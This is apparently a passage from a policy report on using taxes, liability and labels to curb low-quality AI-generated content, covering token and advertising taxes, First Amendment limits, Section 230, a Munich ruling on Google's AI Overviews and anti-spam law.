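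Most other proposals are about money, jobs or ownership. Ramzanali's list of 34 taxes, published in October 2026, includes ten on data centres and ten on AI companies and their products. None is a charge for publishing or for low-quality content. The closest are taxes on tokens, AI revenue, digital services and targeted advertising.

In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), US Representative Greg Casar proposes taxing AI providers on both tokens and computing power, with a higher rate when the users are large corporations. The money would fund public jobs, and Congress would adjust the rate so that new jobs kept pace with those AI eliminated. The tax is partly corrective because Casar also hopes it will slow layoffs, but its rate would follow unemployment, so it could rise while the amount of slop was falling.

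A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would make the biggest AI companies give the public half of their equity. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) say in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that the bill adopts a framework they developed. Public ownership would spread the gains from AI more widely, but the public would then profit when the companies sold more output, whereas a pollution tax discourages output.

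Economists who design taxes to raise money usually want to exempt businesses' use of AI. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect AI to reduce demand for workers, whose wages now provide much of governments' revenue. In the working paper behind that article, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) support a token tax on final consumers. They argue that taxing what a business uses to make its products distorts how it makes them, so taxing the finished product is more efficient. An article excerpted on TaxProf Blog explains that economists such as Lockwood would tax the use of ChatGPT to write a love letter but not to build an advertising campaign.

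This exemption would defeat a tax on slop. A company that runs hundreds of junk sites would probably pay nothing, because it is a business and tokens are one of its inputs, while the person writing the love letter would pay in full. Korinek and Lockwood's argument is sound for raising revenue, but it doesn't apply to an input whose use harms outsiders. To reach page farms, Congress would have to tax business use of tokens, which would make the tax a less efficient way to raise revenue.

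A government can also correct a harm by the way it spends the tax revenue. Pearce would spend the proceeds of an AI tax on employment tax credits and other subsidies for knowledge work. If publishers lose traffic and cut reporting that was worth more than it cost, a subsidy for hiring reporters addresses that loss directly, whatever tax funds it. But the subsidy would not reduce the time readers spend on junk pages.

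### What each tax would reach

Whoever legally owes a tax may not bear its cost. Casar would tax providers instead of consumers, but providers could respond by raising their prices. Faivre and Cen point out that corrective taxes often work this way, because higher prices discourage the harmful use.

| Tax base | Who would pay | Likely response | What would escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | AI providers and their customers | Shorter outputs, fewer drafts, a switch to untaxed models | Producers who run their own models, foreign providers, slop made by hand |
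| Published items | Uploaders or the platforms that host them | Fewer, longer items | Private messages, office documents, foreign websites |
| Platform advertising revenue | Platforms and advertisers | More reliance on subscriptions | Subscription services, email, false bug reports |
| AI company revenue | AI companies and their customers | Higher prices | Free services and freely available models |
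| AI company market value | Shareholders | Little change in output | Small operators that make slop with other companies' models |

Pepi's slop tax would take about 1 percent of market value a year from AI companies above a threshold such as $1 billion, with the rate ranging from 0.5 to 1.2 percent by size. Pepi tentatively estimates that it would raise $200 billion a year, which implies a tax base of about $20 trillion. That revenue is nearly 1,000 times the roughly $210 million he gives as the annual budget of the National Endowment for the Arts. The owner of a few hundred junk sites would fall below the threshold and pay nothing. Pepi's draft also mentions charging platforms that take no action against slop. This would do more to change behaviour, since a platform could avoid the charge by acting.

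A tax on AI companies' revenue would at least reach companies that make no profit. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. But revenue is a poor guide to harm, because a hospital may spend millions on AI without publishing anything, while a spammer may publish junk written by a free chatbot.

A charge per published item, like the volume levy that RightsTech favours, targets the harm more closely. Suppose each new music track cost $2 to upload. A musician who released ten tracks a year would pay $20, while someone who uploaded 10,000 would pay $20,000. If a stream pays a third of a cent, a track needs 600 streams to recover the charge, which most bulk uploads would never get. However, the charge for a generated track with a million streams would still be only $2, the same as for a teenager's first song that nobody plays.

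The charge would also require a definition of an item. If each page counted as an item, a website could combine ten short pages into one long page and pay a tenth as much. RightsTech leaves open whether the company that built the model should pay for everything its business customers produce or share the cost with them.

### Taxing the advertising around the content

Economists proposed taxing digital advertising before slop became a public concern. In *A Tax That Could Fix Big Tech*, a 2019 essay in the *New York Times*, Paul Romer suggested taxing revenue from targeted advertisements, with higher rates for larger companies. He hoped the tax would push platforms toward subscriptions. In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson proposed a much higher rate of 50 percent on a company's annual digital advertising revenue above $500 million.

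An advertising tax would not necessarily change what a platform shows. Suppose a junk post earns 3 cents from advertisers and a careful one earns 2 cents. After a 50 percent tax, the platform keeps 1.5 cents from the first and 1 cent from the second, so it still earns more by showing the junk post.

The result changes if the platform also sells subscriptions. If showing the junk post costs the platform 2 cents in lost subscriptions from annoyed readers, it still gains 1 cent overall before the tax. With the tax, it loses half a cent and has a reason to stop showing the post. Romer's tax would therefore reduce slop mainly by changing how platforms earn money, and a platform with no subscription business might not respond at all.

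The tax could discourage moderation. If a platform spends $1 on removing junk and thereby keeps readers who bring in $1.50 of advertising, it gains 50 cents. A 50 percent tax on gross revenue would leave it 75 cents of the $1.50, less than it spent, so it would have a reason to cut the moderation.

A charge on harmful content itself would avoid this problem. *Misinformation as Information Pollution* (Kazemi and Mihalcea, 2023) proposes a Pigouvian tax on misinformation for social media companies. A company could reduce its bill by controlling the spread of false posts, and would have some freedom in how to do it. But someone would have to decide which posts were false, and taxing slop would also require judging quality.

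Maryland passed the first state tax on digital advertising in the United States in 2021. It charges between 2.5 and 10 percent of the revenue a company earns from digital advertising in the state, depending on the company's worldwide revenue. Companies with less than $100 million in worldwide revenue pay nothing. At the top rate, the platform in the subscription example would keep 2.7 cents from the junk post, more than the 2 cents it loses in subscriptions, so it would still show the post. Maryland wanted the money for schools, and the law treats advertisements beside slop the same as any others.

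### Should the tax rise or fall with volume?

Zhang and Zhang have proposed two rules for setting a tax, and the rules can point in opposite directions. The first comes from the clutter penalty in their 2026 model, β ln(1 + ηD), where D is the volume of AI-generated content. The Pigouvian tax is the slope of this curve:

tax = βη / (1 + ηD)

The formula follows from the fact that when a number rises slightly, its logarithm rises by the increase divided by the number. One more small unit of content adds η to 1 + ηD, so the logarithm rises by η / (1 + ηD), and multiplying by β gives the harm. Zhang and Zhang scale the total number of consumers to one, so they use the same expression for society as a whole.

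With β at 2 and η at 1, the tax is 1.0 when D is 1, 0.5 when D is 3, and 0.2 when D is 9. It falls because each item adds less clutter than the one before. These values of D only illustrate the curve. In the paper's baseline, D is a market share of 35.4 percent, at which the tax would be 1.48, more than the AI-made item's price of 1.10. If η were 0.1 instead, the tax would be only 0.19. Zhang and Zhang don't give η a value, so a regulator can't use the formula to decide whether the tax should more than double the price or raise it by about a sixth.

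The formula also charges producers for harm that nobody suffers in the model. It adds up the clutter penalty for all consumers, but those who buy nothing avoid it, and only 48.2 percent buy anything in the baseline. Counting only buyers would cut the tax from 1.48 to about 0.71.

Falling marginal damage creates a more basic problem, which William Baumol and David Bradford described for pollution in general in 1972. Suppose each unit of AI content produces a benefit of 0.5 after production costs, and D units do 2 ln(1 + D) of damage through clutter. Three units bring a benefit of 1.5 but do 2.77 of damage, for a net loss of 1.27. Producing none avoids the loss, and producing 12 leaves a net gain of 0.87. A regulator who looked only for the point where the benefit and harm of one more unit are equal would choose three units, where the formula gives a tax of 0.5 and the net loss is largest.

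The 2025 paper by Zhang and Zhang uses a different rule, which adjusts the tax according to their Information Pollution Index:

new tax = old tax + k × (index − target) / target

Here k sets how quickly the tax changes. The baseline simulation has an index of 0.694. If the target were 0.6 and k were 10 cents, the tax would rise by about 1.6 cents in each period. It would keep rising by that amount until the index began to fall, even if the earlier increases had no effect.

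The two rules differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about damage. The 2026 formula uses a damage curve on which each added item does less harm than the last. The 2025 paper doesn't specify a curve, and its rule sets the tax to meet a target without measuring the harm from one more item. Raising the tax as pollution grows would match a Pigouvian tax if each added item did more harm than the last, or if the tax had started too low. Otherwise, it could move the tax further from the right level.

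The damage from one more item of AI-generated content may fall as volume grows in a crowded feed but rise in an overloaded public office. A single tax schedule for all such content would therefore be wrong for some of it, even if officials knew the average damage.

The index can also rise for reasons unrelated to output, because it includes a measure of how far detectors lag behind generators. If that measure rose by 0.2, the index, which gives it a weight of 0.15, would rise by 0.03, and the tax in the example above would increase by half a cent. Producers would owe more because a new model had come out, even if they published no more than before.

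The 2025 paper suggests a better way to set the tax, with a formula that multiplies the direct harm from low-quality content by the share that moderation misses. If an item does 50 cents of harm when it gets through and moderators stop 90 percent of such items, the direct part of the tax should be 5 cents. A regulator who ignored moderation would set that part at 50 cents.

### What a token tax would do to a page

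A 1,000-word page takes about 1,300 tokens. If a publisher earns a profit of 50 cents on it, a tax would have to reach that much per page, or about $385 per million tokens, to eliminate the profit. If the model costs $10 per million tokens, generating the page costs 1.3 cents, so the tax would have to be more than 38 times the cost of generation.

Taxes proposed to raise revenue are far below this level. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) uses a 10 percent charge on the provider's token bill as an example. The charge on this page would be 0.13 cents, leaving the publisher more than 49 cents of profit.

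A tax of $385 per million tokens would deter slop, but it would also make much useful work too expensive. Translating a 90,000-word novel produces about 120,000 tokens, so the tax would be $46. A programmer whose AI agent used two million tokens would owe $770. Many models also generate hidden tokens while they reason through a problem, and 20,000 of these would add almost $8 to the cost of an answer.

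The tax would favour careless work over careful work. A writer who had a model draft the same 1,000-word page five times, checking and correcting each version, would owe $2.50, while someone who published the first draft unread would owe 50 cents. Publishers would therefore have a reason to revise less, and the pages they still published could be worse than before.

A tax on output would also apply to pages that do no harm. In the earlier example, both publishers would owe about 50 cents for each 1,000-word page. This matches the average damage from the second publisher's pages but is far too much for the first publisher's, which search filters catch.

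Much smaller charges could stop mass messaging. Suppose a sender has AI write a million separate 150-word messages and makes a total profit of $100. The messages take about 200 million tokens, so a tax of $1 per million tokens would cost the sender $200 and end the business. The same tax would add only 0.13 cents to the cost of the page that earns 50 cents.

A low tax on each item would reduce the number of items more than it reduced the harm, because some items make much more profit than others. Bulk messages each make very little and senders rely on volume, so even a low tax could make many of them unprofitable. A page that reaches the top of the search results can earn enough to cover the tax many times over, and it may also waste the most time because so many people see it.

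Even for messaging, a sender could avoid most of the tax by generating one message and sending a million identical copies, paying tax on 200 tokens instead of 200 million. Filters catch identical messages more easily, so the tax might still help a little. A charge for each message sent, such as a deposit, could not be avoided this way.

### Can officials count tokens?

Tokens are easy to bill for but harder to define in law. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, asks how anyone would identify a single token. AI companies divide text differently, and the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another, so under a fixed tax per token, speakers of some languages would pay more to say the same thing. Irwin and colleagues therefore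 suggest separate rates for groups of models and languages.

Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies, which run many of the models, check the number of tokens that AI providers report. If the check failed, the government would charge for the average number of tokens that such a model uses. Inspectors would examine the model's internal workings only as a last resort. They rate a token tax as highly auditable but acknowledge that the first two methods are still unsolved problems, so for now enforcement would depend on the intrusive inspections they want to avoid. An average charge would also give users no reason to produce less text each time they ran the model.

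The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, relays another objection, that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year for two years. A fixed tax would soon far exceed the price, while a percentage tax would raise very little on the same use. This is a serious objection to a tax meant to raise money, but a weaker one to a corrective tax, because a junk page wastes just as much of a reader's time when it costs less to make. If anything, cheaper generation strengthens the case for keeping the charge per page fixed.

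### How producers would avoid it

Producers can avoid a token tax by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers. No AI company then bills them, and no cloud provider counts their tokens. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem for their plan and suggest research into an international registry of advanced chips. A registry might reveal a large company avoiding the tax, but it would be less useful against slop, which people can produce with a small model that doesn't need advanced chips.

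The incentive to switch to a model run at home grows with the tax. A publisher who generates 1,000 pages a day uses 1.3 million tokens. If tokens cost $10 per million, avoiding a 10 percent tax saves $1.30 a day, which is hardly worth the trouble. Avoiding a tax of $385 per million, the rate that would make slop unprofitable, saves $500 a day, or more than $180,000 a year, which would cover the equipment needed to run the model at home.

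Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a week won't buy a computer to run a model. A high token tax could therefore fall mainly on occasional users and on businesses that follow the rules, while bulk publishers avoided it. Faivre and Cen warn that companies might similarly develop AI internally if the government taxed only the use of outside models. They suggest adding a tax on data centres, but that would not cover a computer in a publisher's office.

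A national token tax would also miss slop produced abroad. Irwin and colleagues would collect the tax where the customer uses the tokens, so AI companies could not avoid it by moving their data centres, and countries without AI companies could still collect revenue. But with slop, the customer who buys the tokens and the reader who loses time may live in different countries. A French token tax would charge an office worker in Lyon for drafting a memo, but not an operator in another country who fills French search results with junk.

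If the United States taxed its own providers, customers could also switch to foreign ones. One objection summarized by The AI Daily Brief is that such a tax would be a subsidy for foreign companies. Congress could require foreign providers to collect the tax on sales to Americans, much as many countries do for digital services. But an unregistered service that sells tokens to a junk publisher has little reason to cooperate.

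Smaller countries may face political retaliation. When European governments introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened tariffs because the taxes fell largely on American companies. Irwin and colleagues hope that a coalition of countries could withstand such pressure.

A tax on platforms' advertising revenue is harder to avoid. A platform that shows advertisements to French readers earns money in France wherever the page's author lives and whichever model wrote it. The government would also audit a few large companies instead of millions of publishers. But the tax would apply to advertising on all of a platform's content, not just slop, and it would miss content that carries no advertising.

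### When a tax on publishing violates free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts taxes that single out publishers. In *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana tax on the advertising revenue of newspapers with more than 20,000 readers a week. Most of the affected papers had opposed the state's powerful senator, Huey Long.

A later case involved a tax more like a token tax. Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publications used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few large newspapers had to pay. In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the tax because it singled out the press and because the exemption concentrated the burden on a small group. The Court ruled this way even though it found no evidence that the state meant to punish the newspapers.

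A tax only on tokens used for publishing would invite the same objection. A tax on all tokens, including those for computer code and customer service, would look more like an ordinary sales tax. In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), the court allowed Arkansas to extend its general sales tax to cable television while exempting newspapers, because the tax was broad and did not depend on what anyone said. A tax on all tokens would therefore be easier to defend in court, but it would be a worse tax on slop because it would also fall on other uses.

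Exempting good content would be legally riskier. Arkansas once taxed general magazines but not religious, professional, trade or sports journals. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), partly because officials had to examine a magazine's content to decide whether to tax it. An official who reads an article to decide whether it is slop would be doing much the same thing. The government would normally have to show that such a tax was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Kazemi and Mihalcea's misinformation tax would also have to meet this test, since the amount due depends on which posts count as false.

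Courts have not settled how far these protections apply to AI output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, to treat its chatbot's output as protected speech. A person who chooses a generated article and publishes it under their own name has a stronger claim than a chatbot company, because they decide what to publish. AI companies that let users generate private text might therefore be easier to tax than the websites whose pages waste readers' time.

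Maryland's advertising tax shows how long such disputes can take, even when a tax does not depend on quality. A state judge ruled in 2022 that the tax violated the First Amendment, the Constitution's limits on state interference with interstate commerce, and a federal law against discriminatory state taxes on internet commerce. Maryland's highest court set that ruling aside in 2023 because the companies should first have gone through the state's tax appeals process. It did not decide whether the tax was lawful. Companies then pursued their challenges in the state's tax court.

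In August 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the part of the law that barred companies from passing the tax on to customers as a separate item on the bill. The judges held that this ban stopped companies from telling customers how the tax affected prices. The federal law on internet taxes applies only to state and local governments, so it would not prevent Congress from passing a national advertising tax. That tax would still have to respect the First Amendment.

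The First Amendment restrains only governments, so a private platform can charge for uploads or reject low-quality work. Zhang and Zhang suggest that a platform could itself impose the tax in their 2026 paper. A music service, for example, could charge $2 per uploaded track and refund artists it trusts. But it would choose the fee that earned it the most, regardless of the harm its uploads did elsewhere.

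## Can liability make producers and platforms pay for the harm?

A government has to set a tax before anyone knows which pages will do damage, but under liability a court waits until someone suffers a loss and then orders whoever caused it to pay. Publishers whose pages harm nobody owe nothing, and no official has to estimate the damage from an average page. The prospect of a lawsuit still influences publishers beforehand. If a page has a 1 percent chance of doing $500 of damage, and the victim is certain to sue and win, the publisher will pay $5 on average, the same as under a tax of $5 a page.

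### How damages act as a price

The Harvard law professor Steven Shavell worked out much of the theory. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, starts from the total cost that a good rule would keep as low as possible:

total cost = x + p(x) × h

If a publisher spends x on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, and h is the harm if one happens, then the expected total cost is x + p(x)h. Suppose an unchecked AI-written article about a restaurant has a 1 percent chance of making a false claim that costs the owner $5,000. The expected harm is $50. A $20 fact-check cuts the chance to 0.2 percent and the expected harm to $10, so the total cost falls from $50 to $30. A publisher who had to pay for the harm would do the check.

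Under strict liability, the publisher pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence, the rule courts use for most accidents, it pays only if it took too little care. Either rule makes the check worthwhile, but negligence doesn't limit the number of articles. Each checked article still does $10 of expected harm, which a careful publisher doesn't have to pay for under negligence. It would publish an article that earns $25 because the check costs only $20, even though the total cost to society is $30. This is a serious weakness in dealing with slop, where much of the harm comes from volume.

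Damages also have to be larger when some victims don't sue. If only one restaurant in ten sues and each that does wins $5,000, the publisher expects to pay $500 for every $5,000 of harm. Awarding $50,000, ten times the harm, brings the expected payment back to $5,000. But if the publisher has only $20,000, it is what lawyers call judgment-proof, and it expects to pay at most $2,000 whatever the court orders.

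Lawsuits are expensive too. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and litigants' time cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. People could insure themselves against losses more cheaply, so the main reason to use liability is to discourage harm.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible can pay, whether they would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability has an advantage when victims notice harm that officials would miss, but rules and taxes work better when victims don't sue or defendants can't pay.

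### Which victims could sue

Few of the harms from AI-generated content meet all the conditions for a successful lawsuit:

| Harm | Would a victim sue? | Could a court trace the cause? | Could the defendant pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False AI Overview about a named business | Yes, if it loses customers | Yes | Yes |
| Invented quotation on a junk news site | Possibly | Only if someone can find the operator | Often not |
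| AI-written fake reviews | A rival business might | With difficulty | Sometimes |
| False bug report | No, with about $260 at stake | Often only to a username | Sometimes |
| Ten seconds lost on a junk page | No, with 5 cents at stake | Yes, but nobody would try | Often not |
| Less trust in news or cover letters | No | No | No single defendant |

Fraud can also cause its victims measurable losses. In 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged the musician Michael Smith with using bots to stream hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, which they said earned him more than $10 million in royalties. Each honest musician lost only a small share of that money, but streaming companies and prosecutors had records they could use to calculate the total.

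Readers have no such records. In theory, they could combine their claims in a class action, but finding and paying each visitor to a junk page would cost far more than the few cents each might receive. Federal courts also require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury. A small one may be enough, since one federal appeals court decided in 2023 that a single unwanted text message qualified. But Congress had already restricted such messages, whereas no law forbids publishing a page that is merely useless.

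### Harm that private law misses

In *Data Pollution*, the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar (2018) makes a similar argument about the personal data that companies collect, comparing leaks and misuse of this data with industrial emissions. Contracts don't control the harm, because customers bargain over their own losses and ignore other people's. He gives three reasons why lawsuits don't control it either.

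Victims often can't prove what caused their loss. Years may pass before a thief uses stolen data, and by then several companies may have leaked the same details. Strict liability doesn't solve this, because victims still have to show which company caused the harm. An employer who no longer trusts cover letters would find it even harder to identify which one caused her distrust.

Courts also struggle to value the harm. People say they care about privacy but give their data away for very little, so a judge has to decide whether to rely on what they say or what they do. A judge would face the same problem with the readers who rated an AI-written story lower but offered about as much for its ending.

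Finally, some of the harm falls on society as a whole, but private plaintiffs can usually recover only their own losses. If someone uses Facebook's data to spread political lies, the damage to an election also affects people who have never used Facebook. Silbey and Hartzog, whom Solove quotes, say slop does similar damage by weakening the assumption of sincerity that people need to work together.

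A court could charge a company for the risk it creates instead of waiting for proof of injury. Ben-Shahar cites an average loss of $1,500 from identity theft. If a data leak raised the risk by one percentage point for each of a million people, the company would owe $15 per person, or $15 million. American courts have mostly rejected such claims, and Ben-Shahar prefers public remedies such as taxes and limits on quantity.

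Under environmental law, government agencies can also sue for damage to natural resources and spend the money on restoring them. An agency could similarly sue a bulk publisher on behalf of all the publisher's readers. Legislators would first have to make the conduct unlawful, and the agency would still need to estimate the damage.

### Germany holds Google responsible for its summaries

Liability has made the most progress against false statements about named businesses. On May 28, 2026, the Munich I Regional Court ordered Google to stop making false claims in AI Overviews about two publishers. An overview had contained claims that a publishing house was linked to subscription scams and operated under changing names (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*).

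German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has told it about an obvious violation. The Munich court treated the overview as Google's own statement, because the system had combined its sources into a new account with claims that appeared in none of them. The court also reasoned that people need search engines to use the internet but can manage without an overview above the links. It therefore denied the overview the protection that ordinary results have.

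Google argued that readers could check the sources, but the court rejected this defence because the overview read like a complete answer. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google repeated the argument after the decision. According to the trade magazine Security Management, the court also found that free speech did not protect the overview's statements because an algorithm had produced them.

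Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The appeal can't reach Germany's Federal Court of Justice because the order is a preliminary injunction. But on May 12 a higher court in Hamm recognised a similar duty under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the federal court, which could settle the question nationally. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* calls the Munich decision a first, though Vetrugno notes that in September 2025 a Hamburg court had already applied defamation-like rules to a claim that a chatbot had made up.

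The Munich order forbids Google to repeat the claims, and German courts can fine a company up to €250,000 for each breach of such an order. Google therefore has a strong reason to fix an error once a court has intervened. But the order doesn't make Google pay for harm already done, so the company has less reason to prevent new errors. To recover damages, the publishers would have to prove fault and a financial loss.

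The decision also changes little for junk sites. Their operators were already responsible for their own pages, and victims' main problems are finding the operators and collecting the money. The decision doesn't help publishers who lose visitors to an accurate overview, either.

### American immunity and generated text

In the United States, Section 230 of a 1996 law prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user uploads a defamatory video to YouTube, the victim can sue the user but generally not YouTube, whether the user filmed the video or generated it with AI.

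The protection is much less certain when the platform's own AI writes the text. Section 230 doesn't cover a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating the information. Google could argue that an AI Overview only rearranges other people's material, but that argument is weak when the summary contains a claim that appears in none of that material. The law's two main sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it doesn't protect generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a 2023 hearing, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

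An AI company can win in court even without immunity. A journalist using ChatGPT received a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025, a Georgia judge dismissed Walters's claim against OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist had not believed the accusation. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered a loss. The Munich court gave much less weight to readers' ability to check. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that American courts should hold the companies accountable too.

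### Fake reviews and the gap in European law

Fake reviews harm both the businesses they attack and the customers they mislead, but neither group can easily prove who wrote them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act instead. An FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 bans businesses from writing, buying or selling fake consumer reviews, including AI-generated ones. The maximum penalty was then $51,744 per violation, but the FTC has to show that the business knew or should have known the review was fake. The ban doesn't apply to websites that only host other people's reviews.

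The rule targets deception, so officials don't have to decide whether a review is well written. It is less clear who else should pay. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed reviews from very little information. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the resulting order, saying that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

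In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive to make claims against AI companies easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission said in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it expected no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Victims therefore depend mainly on national law, as in the German cases.

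The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It will cover injury, damaged property and destroyed data caused by products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It won't cover wasted time, a damaged reputation or purely financial losses, which are the main harms from slop. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content once they know about it, but most slop is legal.

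### What anti-spam law collected

Lawmakers can avoid valuing each loss by fixing the damages in advance. The US CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect in 2004, lets internet providers claim up to $100 for each message with false sender information. Ordinary recipients can't sue under it. If a delivered message wastes 3.5 cents' worth of someone's time, as Rao and Reiley estimate, $100 is nearly 2,900 times the harm. By Shavell's formula, $100 would be the right amount if senders paid for about one in every 2,900 delivered messages.

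Courts awarded enormous sums, but plaintiffs collected little. Facebook won $873 million from the spammer Adam Guerbuez in 2008 and said it was unlikely he could ever pay. A year later, it won $711 million from Sanford Wallace, who had already filed for bankruptcy. In 2016, a criminal court sentenced Wallace to two and a half years in prison and ordered him to pay about $310,000, less than 0.05% of Facebook's award.

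Public enforcement has reached companies with more money, but the penalties have been smaller. In 2024, the security camera maker Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million, partly for sending marketing emails without a way to unsubscribe. The FTC said this was its largest penalty ever under CAN-SPAM. It was a small fraction of the annual cost of spam, which Rao and Reiley had estimated at almost $20 billion.

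Spam did not fall at first after the law took effect. It made up about half of email in mid-2003, according to the filtering company Brightmail, and 85 percent in 2009, according to Kaspersky. The fall to 47 percent in 2024 is weak evidence that the law worked, because filters improved and investigators shut down networks of infected computers. When internet providers disconnected one hosting company, McColo, in November 2008, worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately, then recovered within months.

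American telephone law lets recipients sue, usually for $500 per unlawful call. In 2017, a jury awarded $400 for each of about 51,000 calls by a dealer selling Dish Network's television service. The judge tripled the total to $61 million, which Dish had to pay. Shavell's remedies for judgment-proof defendants include holding a wealthier company responsible for someone it partly controls. Yet the call-blocking company YouMail estimated that Americans received more than 50 billion automated calls in 2024, including lawful ones such as appointment reminders. Fixed damages seem to work better against companies that can be found and can pay than against callers who hide.

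### Adding tests to liability

If a company can't pay for all the harm it might do, regulators can require it to take precautions. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that combining liability with regulation is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators don't know every risk and companies take too little care if they might escape a lawsuit or go bankrupt.

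Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, apply this idea to an AI developer that doesn't know how much harm a new algorithm will do. In their model, the developer suffers from the harm like everyone else but ignores what it does to the other N households:

the developer releases if: u > σ²

society gains if: u > (N + 1) × σ²

Here u reflects the algorithm's value to users, and σ² reflects the expected harm to one person. If N is large, many algorithms pass the first test but fail the second. Making the developer pay for the harm to everyone solves the problem only if the developer has enough money.

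A simplified example shows why testing helps. Suppose an algorithm would earn $10 million but has a 10 percent chance of doing $200 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million, more than the algorithm would earn, so nobody should release it untested. But if the developer can lose only its $10 million of revenue, it expects to keep $9 million and releases the algorithm anyway. Now suppose a small trial first reveals whether the algorithm is harmful. The developer has no reason to release a harmful algorithm, because it would lose all its revenue, but it can release a harmless one and keep the $10 million. Testing alone would not be enough, because a developer who owed nothing for damage could ignore a bad result.

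Guerreiro and colleagues found that combining safety testing with liability comes close to the best outcome when testing is cheap. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* describes the recommended policy as safety testing and "limited liability", but the limit on what developers can pay is part of the problem the policy is meant to address.

In a May 2026 version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) instead recommend testing followed by regulatory approval. They now assume that developers may be more optimistic than the public and that regulators can't see what developers believe. In the example, a developer who thought the chance of harm was 1 percent would expect to pay $2 million and would release the algorithm untested, even if it could afford the full $200 million. A regulator who controls the size of the trial and the final release doesn't need to know what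 the developer thinks. Guerreiro and colleagues still favour charging developers after harm occurs if developers know much more than regulators, the two sides largely agree about the risks, and courts can enforce damages.

Neither policy fits slop well. A trial with 1,000 users could show that a model invents accusations against real people, but not what happens when millions of people use it to fill search results. Regulators also can't withdraw an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. In the newer economic model, regulators simply allow or forbid irreversible releases at the start, when they know least about the harm.

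### Lawful speech and the cost of a defence

A platform that is liable for its users' posts has a reason to remove too many of them. Suppose it earns 1 cent from a post and estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance that the post will lead to a $50,000 claim. The expected cost of the claim is 50 cents, so the platform removes the post, even though it is almost certainly lawful and may be worth far more than a cent to readers.

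Copyright law shows how this can happen. American platforms can avoid damages by removing material after a copyright owner complains. In a 2016 study, Jennifer Urban and colleagues found that almost 30 percent of automated removal requests were of questionable validity. A similar system for slop would let a business complain that a truthful bad review was AI-generated, and the platform would have little to gain by keeping the review up. Making platforms pay only when they ignore a well-supported complaint would reduce the problem, but someone would still have to judge the complaints.

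Legal costs are also a greater burden for small companies. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, estimates that winning an early dismissal costs a platform between $15,000 and $80,000, and that a case that reaches the exchange of evidence can cost more than $500,000. Google can afford either amount, but a forum run by volunteers may have to close even if it would have won. Insurance could spread the risk, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies.

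Early dismissal has become harder to obtain in the western United States. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, ruled in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not a right to avoid a lawsuit. A platform that fails to get a case dismissed under Section 230 therefore can't immediately appeal. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that quick dismissal of weak cases was the law's main benefit. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) warns that large and small services will face longer and more expensive cases. A small service may then find it cheaper to stop accepting users' posts than to litigate whether they are lawful.

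## Do labels and provenance rules reduce the harm?

Taxes and lawsuits make producers pay for harm, while a label only helps other people avoid it. In the first section's example, a junk page earned its publisher 75 cents and wasted ten seconds of each of 100 visitors' time, for a total loss of $5. Suppose a label in the search results lets 80 of them skip the page after one second. Each of the 80 then loses half a cent instead of five cents, and the total loss falls to $1.40. The publisher loses 80 of its 1,000 views, worth 24 cents, but still makes 51 cents, so it has a reason to continue.

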